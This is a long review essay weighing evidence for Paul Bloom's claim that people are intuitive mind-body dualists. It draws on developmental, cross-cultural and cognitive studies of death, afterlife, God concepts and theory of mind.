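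Bloom can drop the claim that babies are super-dualists without dropping his main argument. That argument includes the claim that both systems apply to people, which fits a baby who sees a hand as solid and a reach as aimed at a goal better than a baby who sees only souls. Saxe and her colleagues think that most accounts of core knowledge predict this anyway. The systems work automatically and in parallel, so one moving thing can activate several at once, and a person would count as *either* an agent or an object only if one system suppressed the other. They suggest that people easily see that a human being is both, but find it hard to understand how anything can be both.

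If infants see a hand as solid, that knowledge could come from either the object system or the agent system. The object system might respond to hands as well as to trains, as Bloom and Berent's argument requires. But Spelke's object system represents things that move only when something touches them, and she mentions walls and teleporting in her account of *agents*. If the agent system also has a rule that agents cannot pass through things, then the system Bloom describes as for souls already represents beings with solid bodies. An infant with such a system would have to learn or work out that a mind could exist without a body. Looking times alone can't be used to identify which system is responsible, because an infant would stare at an arm passing through a wall in either case.

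## Do young children separate mind from body?

By the age of four or five, children can answer questions, so researchers no longer have to rely on looking times. They can ask children whether a dead mouse still loves its mother, or whether a copy of a hamster would remember them. Bloom uses answers like these as evidence that children separate bodies from souls.

The age at which children give dualist answers matters as much as the answers themselves. If dualism about the dead comes naturally, it should appear early and, as Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does the Body Survive Death?*, fade as children learn more biology. If children learn it from adults, it should grow with age. This argument depends on the youngest children understanding the questions, and it is often doubtful that they do.

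### What a dead mouse can still do

In 2004 Jesse Bering, who explains afterlife beliefs by our inability to imagine having no mental states, published a study with David Bjorklund in which children watched a puppet show where an alligator eats a mouse. The experimenter explained that the mouse was not alive any more, and the children were then asked questions about it. Bloom lists several in *Therefore I Am*, a chapter of *Descartes' Baby*. Some were about the mouse's body, such as whether it would need to go to the bathroom and whether its ears and brain still worked. Others were about its mind, such as whether it was thinking about the alligator and whether it still wanted to go home.

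Children aged four to six generally understood that the mouse's body, including its brain, had stopped working. But over half of them said its hunger, thoughts and wishes continued. In his talk the same year, Bloom adds that children tended to say the mouse still loved its mother, still liked cheese and knew it was dead.

The evidence is the contrast between these answers and what the same children said about the mouse's ears and brain. "Over half" is not impressive by itself, since a child who answers yes-or-no questions at random will say yes about half the time. The line between body and mind is also debatable. Bloom counts hunger as mental, though it depends on having a stomach, and researchers who classify such cases differently get results that are hard to compare.

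A survival judgement, that some state or capacity continues after death, is also an imperfect sign of dualism. Bloom says that someone can be a dualist and think that the soul dies with the body. A Christian who expects God to raise her body, brain included, can believe in an afterlife without being a dualist.

Bering and Bjorklund reported that older children made fewer survival judgements about the mind than younger ones. They concluded that children start by assuming that the mind goes on after death, and that biological knowledge gradually suppresses this assumption. But children can make fewer survival judgements without becoming less dualist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of young children say that the mouse's love goes on and 40 per cent say that its brain does, and that the figures for older children are 40 and 5. Fewer of the older children think that love outlasts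 death, yet the gap between mind and body has widened from 20 points to 35. Astuti and Harris (2008) reached much the same conclusion in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, after a close reading of the results from Bering's group. The gap persisted or grew between the ages of 5 and 12, and it was large in adults.

### Corpses and tombs in Madagascar

The anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris studied the Vezo, who live by fishing on the west coast of Madagascar. Vezo toddlers play with live fish until the fish die. When a parent dies, adults make the children look at the body before they nail down the coffin. Adults also work hard to keep their ancestors happy, because they think an angry ancestor can make people ill. They explain almost none of this to children, hoping that ignorance will protect them.

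Astuti asked 18 five-year-olds and 16 seven-year-olds about a dead man and a dead bird. Half of the questions were about the body ("Do his eyes work or not?") and half about the mind ("Does he remember where his house is or not?"). In 80 per cent of their answers, the seven-year-olds said that the process had stopped, and they did not distinguish between body and mind. The five-year-olds said so 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

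In another study, 56 people aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults heard one of two stories. In one, a man dies of malaria in hospital. In the other, a man dies surrounded by his grandchildren, who now often dream of him, and his family has finished work on his tomb.

| | Ages 8–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a bodily process had stopped | 87% | 91% |
| Answers that a mental process had stopped | 75% | 61% |
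| People who said that everything had stopped, after the hospital story | 46% | 35% |
| People who said that everything had stopped, after the tomb story | 4% | 17% |

The gap between body and mind was 12 percentage points for the younger group and 30 for the adults. Most of the change came from what Astuti and Harris call cognitive processes, which in this study were knowing one's wife's name, remembering one's house and missing one's children.

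Harris and Marta Giménez had already found a similar effect of framing in Madrid. They told children of 7 and 11 a story about the death of a grandparent, in which either a doctor or a priest talked to the grandchild. Children who heard about the doctor said that most processes stop at death. Those who heard about the priest more often said that some go on, especially mental ones. The 11-year-olds showed this double view of death more clearly than the 7-year-olds. In Bering's later work in Spain, children at Catholic schools were also less likely than those at secular schools to say consistently that everything stops, and the difference was greatest among the oldest.

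In Madagascar and Spain, age and religious practice both strengthen the idea that the mind outlasts the body. A 2012 review, *The coexistence of natural and supernatural explanations across cultures and development*, finds that supernatural explanations often become more common with age, and that the same person will use both kinds of explanation for the same event.

The Vezo evidence has two weak points. Vezo five-year-olds are shy of adults who ask questions, so they may know more than they showed. And the seven-year-olds never heard the tomb story, which might have led them to separate mind from body. Astuti and Harris also say that their data do not show whether people are natural dualists. But Bloom claims more specifically that once children learn that their bodies will be destroyed, "the notion of an afterlife comes naturally." Vezo seven-year-olds know well what happens to dead bodies,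 and they showed no sign of that notion.

### Before you were conceived

Children's answers about death could repeat what they have heard, since ghosts appear in so many stories, films and religions. So Emmons and Kelemen (2014), in *The Development of Children's Prelife Reasoning*, asked children in Ecuador about themselves in the time before they were conceived, which few traditions discuss.

The 283 children were between 5 and 12 years old. Some lived in a mostly Catholic urban area near Quito, and others were Shuar, an indigenous people of the Amazon basin who hunt and grow their own food. According to Moran's *Hardwired for Immortality*, Natalie Emmons chose the Shuar because she thought that children who see so much of birth and death would take a more biological view. To make the periods clear, the researchers used drawings of a baby, a young woman, and the same woman when pregnant.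 Even so, children under seven could not tell the time before conception from the time in the womb, so only the results from age seven up count.

According to Pacific Standard's *Intuitions of Our Immortality*, urban children of seven and eight said 70 per cent of the time that their emotions had worked before conception, and Shuar children said so 55 per cent of the time. Both groups credited their earlier selves with more mental than bodily abilities, but did not entirely deny the bodily ones. Such answers became less common with age, as children began to give biological reasons. According to Parenting Science, the figure for emotions was 25 to 30 per cent among 11- and 12-year-olds.

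This is the best evidence for the nativist account, because children gave such answers without having heard them from adults, and gave fewer as they got older. But it is weaker than it looks, because children who have heard no story about life before conception may still have ideas about souls. A seven-year-old who has been to church for years may believe that part of her will go on after death, and apply that idea to the time before she was conceived. The questions may have encouraged this, since asking a child how she felt before she was conceived suggests that she existed then.

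The children also said that they had had emotions and, to a lesser extent, desires, but not thoughts or memories. These are odd answers for dualists, as Descartes would have put thought first. It makes sense that the children denied having memories, since someone who has not lived yet has nothing to remember, but that doesn't explain why they denied thinking too. Emmons and Kelemen (2015) found the same preference for emotions and desires when they asked about the womb and infancy, where the preference has nothing to do with a life outside the body. Children may see feelings as the core of a person, whether or not they think a person can exist without a body.

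The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches children from about age three that before they were born they lived in heaven, had a "spirit body" that could walk, talk and see, and could think, learn and remember. Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs about Origins and Eternal Life*, questioned 59 members of the church aged 7 to 12 and 38 adults. The children's answers came close to their parents' only at 11 or 12, and children of all ages were most consistent about emotions.

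Kelemen and colleagues conclude that children learn doctrine quickly when it fits their intuitions and slowly when it doesn't. That seems reasonable, though lessons about a loving Heavenly Father may also have helped them learn the doctrine about emotions sooner. Together with the results from Ecuador, the study suggests that what happens to children's early answers depends largely on teaching. The idea of having existed before conception fades where adults never mention it and develops into a full doctrine where they teach it.

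### What the brain is for

When Bloom's son Max was six, he told his father that he could be sent to bed but not made to sleep, because sleeping was up to his brain. When Bloom asked what else the brain did, Max said it was for seeing, hearing and solving problems such as sums. Max said that he himself did the dreaming, feeling sad, loving his brother and pretending to be a kangaroo, though his brain might help.

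Bloom says experiments have found similar views among other children of about this age. Five-year-olds know where the brain is and that people can't think without it, but they don't believe they need it to pretend to be a kangaroo, or even to hop or brush their teeth. In his view, these children treat the brain as a tool that the soul uses for difficult thinking. But hopping is a physical activity, so children who say it doesn't need the brain probably just don't know much about what the brain does. Their ignorance could also explain why they say the same about love and pretending.

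Imagined brain transplants offer a more direct test. In 1990 Carl Johnson asked children to imagine their own brain in the body of a pig. Few five-year-olds thought the creature would have a child's memories and preferences, but most seven-year-olds did. Gail Gottfried and her colleagues later found a similar change between the ages of five and eight, using stories in which one animal gets another's brain.

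The five-year-olds' answers fit two almost opposite views. A dualist who thinks of the brain as a tool would give them, and so would a child who thinks that a pig's memories belong to its body. By seven or eight, children tie memory and personality to a physical organ, so on this measure they become less dualist with age. Both accounts can explain this change, because children learn about the brain at school.

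Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005), in *If it's in your mind, it's in your knowledge*, suspected that children hear much more about minds than about brains. They searched transcripts of four American children's conversations at home, recorded when the children were between two and five, and found 185 uses of "mind" (as in "change your mind") and 36 of "brain". Only nine of the remarks about brains referred to anything mental.

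The researchers then told 23 five-year-olds and 20 seven-year-olds stories in which magic left a creature with a body that did not match its brain, or with one that did not match its mind. Children were better at recognizing who the creature really was when the mismatch was with the mind. This fits Bloom's view, since the children followed the mind from one body to another. It fits the learning account equally well, since they had heard people speak of "minds" that remember and decide. The result may also just reflect the meaning of the word "mind", because saying that someone's mind has moved is nearly the same as saying that her memories have moved.

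### A copied hamster

Children may say that a mind can move because they have heard the idea in fairy tales, but they are less likely to have heard a story about a machine that copies hamsters. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster and told them about its hidden physical features, such as a blue heart and a marble in its stomach. The hamster also had experiences it might remember, such as seeing a drawing the child had made. The experimenters put it into a machine that seemed to produce a second, identical hamster, and asked the children what the second one had in common with the first.

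The children thought that more of the physical features than of the memories had carried over. In a further study, children thought that events recorded by a camera were more likely to be copied than the hamster's memories were. This suggests that children did not simply think a copy can't contain a record of past events, for instance because the second hamster had never seen the drawing.

This control makes the study one of the better pieces of evidence for Bloom, who took part in it. It shows that five-year-olds do not think of memories as they think of a marble or a photograph. But they may not think that memories are immaterial. A child who doesn't know that the brain stores memories has no reason to expect a copy of the body to include them. The researchers conclude only that young children think "some mental properties are distinct from physical ones". Because all the children were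 five or six, the study can't show whether such answers become more or less common with age. If seven- and eight-year-olds, who have begun to link memory to the brain, also said that the copy lacked the memories, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation.

### What children think God is like

Shtulman proposes testing intuitive dualism by finding out whether children first imagine a god with a body or without one, and the results go against the theory. Young children are as likely to say that God eats, grows and stretches as that he thinks, dreams and talks, and they attribute more human properties to God than their parents do. Asked to draw God, young children usually draw a man, whereas adolescents tend to draw a symbol such as a cross or a beam of light. One child described God as "a good man who knows everything about the future".

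To separate the effects of age from those of religious teaching, Shtulman and his colleagues interviewed Hindu and Muslim children in India, where many children of each religion know something about the other. Hindu art gives gods such as Ganesha human-like bodies, while Islam discourages people from imagining God in human form and forbids pictures of him. If children began by thinking of all gods as bodiless minds, their ideas about Hindu gods should change most as they grew up.

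Children of every age and both religions said Ganesha had human properties such as eating, jumping and sitting. Ideas about Allah changed with age. Younger Hindu children said he had nearly as many human properties as Ganesha. Older Muslim children gave him far fewer, and these were usually mental, such as thinking and talking. So the children needed both time and the right teaching to form an idea of something like a mind without a body.

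Shtulman overstates his case when he says that children think a person's mental life stops at death just as bodily functions do. The Vezo seven-year-olds thought so, but the American children who were asked about the mouse did not. A child who imagines God with a body also need not be a materialist. Bloom's dualists think of people as souls that live in bodies, so a child who models God on the people she knows would naturally give him a body too. The evidence from India counts more heavily against the idea that children can easily think of a mind with no body at all. Bloom needs that idea to explain why people so readily believe in spirits, but children seem to come to it late and with help, at least when they think about God.

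## Are adults everywhere dualists?

If having separate systems for bodies and agents makes people dualists, adults everywhere should show signs of dualism, whatever their religion or schooling. Researchers have looked for these signs mainly in what people say about the dead. Before 2021, most of these studies tested between 46 and 260 adults each, in only a few cultures.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, compared six populations, including non-Western societies with very different beliefs. As in earlier studies, people were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that perceptions and bodily states do. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can think as dualists but do not do so by default. On their view, which they call intuitive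 materialism, our ordinary ways of reasoning about minds and death lead us to judge that mental life stops when the body dies.

Shtulman draws an even stronger conclusion from their results. He says that the Shuar of Ecuador and the people of Storozhnitsa, Ukraine, did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of state and thought that everything stops.

### A grandmother in 24 countries

Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, gave a short story to 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Bill and his grandmother are very close and walk in the park together every week. She falls ill and the hospital cannot save her. Half of the participants read that a doctor told Bill she was dead, and the others read that a priest, or a local equivalent such as a rabbi or an imam, told him she was with God. Everyone then answered six yes-or-no questions about the grandmother.

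| Can Bill's grandmother still… | Kind of state | Participants who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| be hungry? | Bodily | 5% |
| have a working brain? | Bodily | 11% |
| hear Bill's voice? | Bodily | 33% |
| know his favourite food? | Mental | 42% |
| want to talk to him? | Mental | 42% |
| love him? | Mental | 59% |

The results of *Does she still love and feel hungry?* support both sides. One version of its abstract calls mind-body dualism "culturally universal" and also concludes that "intuitive materialism is the cross-cultural norm". The other version says only that materialist beliefs and the belief that the mind survives death are both widespread.

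### Two ways to count the same answers

The comparison relevant to dualism is between mental and bodily states. On average, participants said that 47.4 per cent of the mental states survived and 16.1 per cent of the bodily ones, a gap of 31.3 points. The figure was higher for mental states in all 24 countries.

One way to look for materialism is to count how many of the six states each person thought had survived. The most common total was zero, both in the whole sample and in every country except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore (19 of 24). Even for mental states, participants answered no slightly more often than yes.

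Most participants thought that something survived, although the largest single group said that nothing did. Out of every 100 participants, 39 had a total of zero. The other 61 had totals from one to six, an average of about ten people per total.

We can't tell from either count how many individuals separated mind from body, but we can work out an upper limit. The 39 who said that nothing survives treated mental and bodily states alike, as did the 2 who said that everything does, so at most 59 in 100 could have separated them. If the whole gap of 31.3 points came from those 59, their own average gap was about 53 points, which means they thought that about 1.6 more of the three mental states survived than of the three bodily ones. The figures are consistent with up to three-fifths of adults distinguishing mind from body quite sharply when they think about the dead, and the rest not distinguishing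 them at all.

The two measures also rank countries differently. In this table, the figures for single countries are averages over the three states of each kind.

| | Bodily states survive | Mental states survive | Gap | Commonest number of surviving states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15% | 67% | 52 points | 3 or 4 |
| United States | 19% | 57% | 38 points | 0 |
| India | 41% | 66% | 25 points | 3 or 4 |
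| Netherlands | 7% | 22% | 15 points | 0 |
| All 24 countries | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 0 |

Indian participants were far more willing than Americans to say that something survives death, but the gap in India was smaller because 42 per cent of Indian participants said the dead woman still had a working brain. The Dutch gap was also small, but because few Dutch participants thought anything survived. A small gap can therefore mean either that people expect both mind and body to continue after death or that they expect neither to.

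Comparisons between countries also need some caution. The Dutch participants came from an online panel and averaged 58, while the Singaporeans were students who averaged 22. People also do not sort the states in the same way everywhere. In most countries, answers about hearing went with answers about love and knowledge, but in India and China they did not. The main results held when Hoogeveen and colleagues counted hearing as mental. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues asked 711 adults and 693 children in five countries simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. They worked out people's categories from the answers instead of deciding in advance what counts as mental.

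### What a yes might mean

If people have an intuition that minds survive death, and religion only adds details, some people should deny an afterlife but say that the dead grandmother still loves Bill. Only 5.8 per cent of participants rejected an afterlife outright and also said that some state survived, while 19.4 per cent believed at least somewhat in an afterlife but said that nothing survived. Hoogeveen and colleagues see this as a problem for intuitive dualism, and I think they are right if the theory is that people intuitively expect an afterlife. It is less of a problem for the claim that minds seem distinct from bodies, since a dualist may think that the soul dies too.

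In a well-known 2002 study, Jesse Bering found that over half of the people who said they did not believe in an afterlife still judged that emotions or knowledge continue after death. The share was also smaller in the 24 countries, where 16.9 per cent of atheists who denied an afterlife said that at least one state continues.

Those who said yes may not have meant it literally. Someone may say that a dead woman still loves her grandson because the alternative sounds cold, or because they are playing along with the story. Hoogeveen and colleagues raise both possibilities, though they also note that when Bering asked people to explain their answers, the explanations nearly always agreed with the original yes or no. But a person can sincerely believe that someone "goes on" without believing in a soul. *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?* reports that most of the 387 Finns it studied, recruited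 through pro-science organisations, expected consciousness to end at death, but many also said that people continue in some form, usually in others' memories or in the cycles of nature.

The gap between mental and bodily states may not be a sign of dualism, though both sides have treated it as one. Participants also chose among seven pictures of two circles, one for the mind and one for the body, which ranged from separate to overlapping. If the gap reflects a belief that mind and body are separate, people who chose separate circles should have shown a larger gap. They did not, and the data were about 14 times more likely if the choice of picture made no difference than if it did. However, the pictures may be a poor measure of what people think.

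The gap grew with religiosity, from an estimated 17 points among the least religious participants to 43 among the most religious. Mentioning a priest raised the share of yes answers by about ten points but did not widen the gap. In an earlier comparison by Watson-Jones and colleagues, a religious story made Americans more likely to say that both kinds of state survive, while in Vanuatu it mostly affected bodily states. Yet religious countries had, if anything, smaller gaps than secular ones. The measure of religion may miss much of what people learn about the dead. In China, for example, less than a fifth of people belong to a religion, but over 70 per cent take part in ancestor worship.

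### Penny and the triangle

People's answers to questions about the dead depend on what they have been taught about death, and the questions use words such as "know" and "love" that may not translate neatly. Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, including Bloom, avoided both problems by using a cartoon in *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (2013; final version published 2018).

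The main character is a pentagon called Penny who likes cake. In the last scene, a wall with a small gap stands between her and a cake. She tries to squeeze through, fails, moves away and stops. Then a small triangle that has been lying still comes to life, looks at the cake and goes through the gap to reach it. The experimenter asks the viewer to point to Penny. Someone who points to the triangle seems to think Penny has changed bodies.

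The researchers varied the hints. In some versions the pentagon moved towards the triangle before it stopped, and in others it moved away. In some, its eyes vanished and a pair of eyes appeared on the triangle. With the weakest hints about 10 per cent of viewers pointed to the triangle, and with the strongest about 70 per cent. Moving a bow tie across instead of eyes made no difference.

The team tested 180 Canadian children aged 2 to 10 at a science museum, and 42 children and 38 adults on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island with no reliable electricity and almost no television. If people absorb dualism from Western culture, Canadians should see more body-switching than Fijians, and older Canadian children more than younger ones. But age made no reliable difference, and Fijians reported more switches than Canadians. Among the Fijians, each year of formal schooling lowered the odds of pointing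 to the triangle by 20 per cent. At that rate, if half of a group without schooling pointed to the triangle, about 25 per cent would do so after five years of school.

This is good evidence against the idea that dualism comes from the West, but weaker evidence on whether people learn dualism from their own culture. Ancestor gods, spirits and witchcraft are part of ordinary life on Yasawa, so villagers with less schooling may have heard more about spirits and less about brains. The hint that mattered most in Canada is also ambiguous, because eyes are parts of a body. A viewer who sees Penny's eyes leave the pentagon and appear on the triangle could conclude that a piece of Penny has moved. And as with Kafka's insect, a mind that changes bodies still has a body, so a viewer could believe that Penny's mind has moved without believing that minds can exist without bodies.

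### The dead have bodies

Hodge (2008) observes in *Descartes' Mistake* that artists and storytellers usually depict the dead with bodies. Hodge argues that if we are intuitive dualists of Descartes' kind, we must think of people as immaterial minds by default and without reflection. This should be most obvious when we think about death, when the mind is supposed to leave the body. We would picture the dead as pure minds and care no more about a corpse than about an empty sweet wrapper.

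Almost everywhere, people act as if the body still matters after death. They treat corpses with respect, and many cultures have buried their dead with food, horses, guards or slaves, which would be of little use to a mind without a body. In the *Odyssey*, the dead drink blood so that they can speak. Even the idea that a soul travels to another world conflicts with Descartes's dualism, because only something with a location can travel.

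Bloom had anticipated part of this. He suggested that we look after a body because it was the soul's most prized possession, and that we visit graves because we cannot get any closer to the dead. Hodge replies that this doesn't explain why people have tried to make bodies last long after anyone would visit them. He also points out that Bloom contradicts himself. Bloom writes that ghosts are memorable because their lack of a material body violates common sense, which would make the idea of a person without a body counterintuitive.

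Bloom could reply that people naturally think of a mind as distinct from its body but are still startled by a mind without a body. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that people do not find it easy to think of spirits, and Bloom wanted his theory to explain why they do.

Hodge's evidence is limited, because a painter has to give a dead king some visible form and a storyteller needs a character who can talk. The dead in these stories also lack some of what bodies normally have. Odysseus tries three times to embrace his dead mother, and each time she slips through his arms like a shadow. The colleague who presented Hodge's article on the website of the International Cognition and Culture Institute doubted that ideas of the afterlife are such strong evidence. These ideas do show that people rarely think of the dead as Descartes would, which counts against Bloom's strongest statements, but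 not that people think of a person as nothing more than a body.

### God inside a boulder

Barlev and Shtulman agree with Bloom that people base their ideas of gods and spirits on their idea of a person. But they think this idea includes a body, so people have to learn to conceive of a mind without one and never find it entirely natural. On their account, ideas of bodiless beings are common because they are odd. They catch our attention, are easy to remember and give us something to talk about as we try to reconcile them with our other beliefs. This is very similar to Bloom's explanation of why ghosts are memorable.

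According to Shtulman, Finnish adults attributed to God 22 per cent of the physical properties on a list, American adults 35 per cent and Hindu adults in India 60 per cent. Adults who give God very few human properties tend to leave out mental ones as well. They seem to imagine a force or an energy rather than the bodiless mind that a dualist would expect.

People can also profess one idea of God and use another. In a 1996 study, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave adults stories about God and later asked them to recall the stories. Nearly all of them said that God knows everything and is everywhere. But after a story in which God listened to two birds at an airport as a jet landed, some recalled that the noise of the jet had stopped him from hearing the birds. However, the stories described God in very human terms, which may have encouraged this.

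Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, therefore used a test that did not involve stories. Christian believers judged, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether statements about God were true or false according to Christian teaching. Some statements are true of both God and an ordinary person (he can be inside a church), while others are true only of God (he can occupy the space inside a boulder). If believers think of God as a person with a body, they should hesitate over statements true only of God, even when they know the right answer.

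In the first experiment, 127 believers judged statements about God more slowly and less accurately when Christian teaching conflicted with what is true of ordinary people. This held for statements about both his mind, such as whether any of his beliefs are false, and his physical nature. The delay was more than twice as long for the physical statements. In a preregistered repeat, 19 students judged 94.9 per cent of the physical statements correctly when teaching and intuition agreed, and 90.0 per cent when they conflicted. A third experiment, with 219 believers, found similar effects for Jesus and the Holy Spirit. In a fourth, 69 believers judged many of the same statements with "my priest" in place of "God". The delay disappeared, so awkward wording had not caused it.

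Barlev and colleagues argue that if people are intuitive dualists, they should have trouble only with the statements about God's mind, because a natural dualist should find a God without a body easy to imagine. Their results are hard to reconcile with that version of the theory. But Descartes thought that a mind takes up no space, so a believer who pictured God as a Cartesian mind would also hesitate to place him inside a boulder. Slow answers to such statements may mean only that people find it hard to think of someone who is everywhere at once. The doctrine that God has no body is a better test, but the researchers combined it with the other physical statements in a single score.

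### Sorting words

Apart from these delays, all the evidence described so far comes from answers that people had time to consider. Berent and Sansiveri used a fast sorting task to test whether people who reject dualism might still be dualists without realizing it.

A word such as "knowledge" appears on a screen below two labels, such as "mind" and "airy". Participants press one key if the word belongs under either label and another if it belongs under neither. In other rounds the labels are "mind" and "solid", or "body" with either "airy" or "solid". Someone who already connects minds with airy things should find "mind" and "airy" easier to remember together, and so answer faster or make fewer mistakes. In the rounds about solid and airy things, the words for solid things were "chair", "table", "stone" and "brick", and those for airy things were "wind", "fume", "smoke" and "steam".

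| Experiment | Participants | Words for the mind | Labels compared | Label that made "mind" easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Knowledge and beliefs | Object, stuff | Neither |
| 2 | 32 | Emotions | Object, stuff | Neither |
| 3 | 32 | Knowledge and beliefs | Solid, airy | Airy |
| 4 | 60 | Knowledge and beliefs | Solid, airy | Airy |
| 5 (preregistered) | 80 | Knowledge and beliefs | Solid, airy | Airy |

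"Body" was easier with "object" or "solid" in all five experiments. "Stuff" unsurprisingly did not help with "mind", since it meant things like water and sand, which other participants rated as clearly material.

In the last two experiments, participants also rated 46 statements about the mind and brain or the afterlife on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more dualism. Berent and Sansiveri looked at those who scored below the midpoint on both subjects, 16 people in the fourth experiment and 28 in the fifth. These people still did better when "mind" appeared with "airy" than with "solid". In the fifth experiment, the overall pattern was about as strong among the 28 as in the whole group (0.68 against 0.65, on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1). Berent and Sansiveri call such people closet dualists.

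The 28 closet dualists had not rejected dualism very firmly, though. They averaged 2.77 on the statements about mind and brain, just below the neutral score of 3. A sample of committed materialists would be a stronger test. Nearly all the participants were also students at one American university, and most were native English speakers, so the experiments cannot show whether adults everywhere are dualists.

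### Is an association a belief?

Berent and Sansiveri borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", which means a mental state that can be active whatever we believe. For example, rubber vomit disgusts people who know that it is rubber. Berent and Sansiveri therefore do not claim that their participants secretly believe in souls. Bloom expects dualism to be like this, in himself as well as in others, so an association that persists in people who deny dualism is the right *kind* of evidence for his claim.

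The association may still not be evidence of dualism. "Knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion" are abstract nouns, and participants might connect them with smoke only because we cannot touch or see what they name. If "justice", "Tuesday" and "seven" also went better with "airy" than with "solid", the results would be about abstract words in general and would not show how people think of minds. A programmer may think of software as light and airy without supposing that it could run without a computer. The results would support Bloom only if people associated minds with being *separable* from bodies, and no word-sorting study tested that.

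Berent has other evidence that comes closer. In her summary for the Cognitive Science Society, she reports comparing people's expectations about a perfect copy of a body with their expectations about the afterlife. As she had predicted, people judged thoughts less likely than sensations, actions and emotions to appear in the copy, but not less likely to survive death.

They also judged that a person was more likely to keep knowledge that might be innate, such as the difference between living and lifeless things, than learned knowledge, such as the difference between Paris and London. Berent attributes this to essentialism, which she thinks competes with dualism. For the same reason, Hodge's horses and guards would be no more of a problem for her view than hungry ghosts are.

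The answers about Bill's grandmother count somewhat against this account. Berent and Sansiveri regard emotions as partly embodied, so dualism alone predicts that people will judge knowledge more likely than love to survive death. Yet in all 24 countries, more people said that the grandmother still loved Bill than that she still knew his favourite food. Berent could answer that love seems to be part of who the grandmother was, while a favourite food is trivial knowledge. But then the most common survival judgement, that she still loves Bill, owes more to essentialism or affection than to dualism. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest also asking about trivial emotions, such as whether a dead man still loves watching Netflix. If people said that he stops loving Netflix but still loves his wife, we would know that they were not simply sorting states into mental and bodily.

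## Does theory of mind produce dualism?

Bloom and Berent both expect people with a weaker theory of mind to be less dualist. Researchers cannot switch off a person's theory of mind to test this, so Berent has compared groups she expects to differ in it. With Alexzander Sansiveri, she has also tested whether language models, which have no innate theory of mind, give dualist answers.

### A copied body and a surviving mind

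Berent's comparisons use two tasks and a list of 80 traits. Half are epistemic states, such as having a concept of a person, and the rest are actions and emotions, such as squatting down or feeling angry. In the replica task, participants imagine an exact copy of an adult's body, including the brain, and say which of the person's traits the copy would have. In the afterlife task, they say which traits would persist after death.

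A materialist should expect the copy to have all the traits and the dead person to have none, while a dualist should expect the copy to lack thoughts and the dead person to keep them.

In 2022 Berent, Rachel Theodore and Erick Valencia gave the tasks to autistic and non-autistic adults. They expected autistic people to be less dualist, because many psychologists think that autism impairs theory of mind. Hibbert (2022) reports in *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* that autistic people were more likely to see body and mind as one. In Nautilus' *Why do people believe in ghost stories*, Berent writes that non-autistic participants were not sure that thoughts would transfer to the copy, but believed that thoughts would persist after death. Autistic participants thought that the copy would have the thoughts, but were not sure that thoughts would outlast the body.

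For her 2023 study, Berent recruited 240 non-autistic adults online, half of them men, because women do slightly better on average in tests of theory of mind. In her statistical model, men's odds of saying that the copy would have a given thought were about 2.7 times women's. The difference for actions and emotions was smaller and not reliable. In the afterlife task, men's odds of saying that a trait would persist were about half of women's, regardless of the kind of trait. A general tendency to say yes can't explain both results, since men said yes more often than women in one task and less often in the other.

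The same people then judged 20 short stories about what someone believes. In one, Lisa last saw Jacob asleep on the beach, but he has since gone swimming, and participants had to say whether Lisa believes he is sleeping. Men were slightly less accurate than women (p = 0.04) and slightly slower (p = 0.05).

### What the dualism score measures

To connect the two abilities in individuals, Berent gave each participant a dualism score:

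dualism score = (E − N in the afterlife task) + (N − E in the replica task)

E is the proportion of epistemic states to which the participant says yes, and N is the same proportion for actions and emotions. In an invented example, a woman says that 60 per cent of the epistemic states and 40 per cent of the actions and emotions survive death, and that the copy has 40 per cent of the epistemic states and 70 per cent of the actions and emotions. Her score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, on a scale from −2 to 2.

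The score measures how differently a person treats thoughts and other traits, which is not quite the same as how dualist she is. A thorough materialist scores 0 because she says that the copy has every trait and that none survives death. A dualist who puts a person's whole psychology in the soul, including anger and habits of movement, also scores 0, because she says that the copy has none of the traits and that all of them survive death.

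In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* (2026), Berent, Boccagno and Hooley use a simpler measure that avoids this problem. They subtract the proportion of yes answers in the afterlife task from the proportion in the replica task, so the materialist scores 1 and the dualist −1. But the 2023 correlation between dualism and theory of mind depends on the older score, half of which comes from the afterlife task. In that task, participants as a whole did not reliably judge thoughts more likely to survive than actions and emotions.

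### How strong is a correlation of 0.24?

Among the 217 people in the analysis, those who judged the stories more accurately tended to have higher dualism scores, with a correlation of 0.24. The two measures therefore share just under 6 per cent of their variation (0.24 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two participants at random, the one who is better at the stories will also be the more dualist about 58 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the measures were unrelated. The sample size leaves the correlation quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.36.

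We would expect a weak correlation if theory of mind is one influence among several. Twenty short stories are also a crude test, and random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

Carelessness, though, could produce a correlation where there is no real link. Someone who clicks through the survey without reading will get only about half of the stories right and will say yes about as often for thoughts as for actions and emotions, so her dualism score will be close to 0. Attentive participants will do better on the stories, and any distinction they draw between thoughts and other traits will show up in their scores. Berent excluded one person who got almost every story wrong and others whose answers in the dualism tasks were far from the average, but this would not catch everyone who answered at random. Skill with language could have a similar effect, because every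 task consists of reading and judging sentences.

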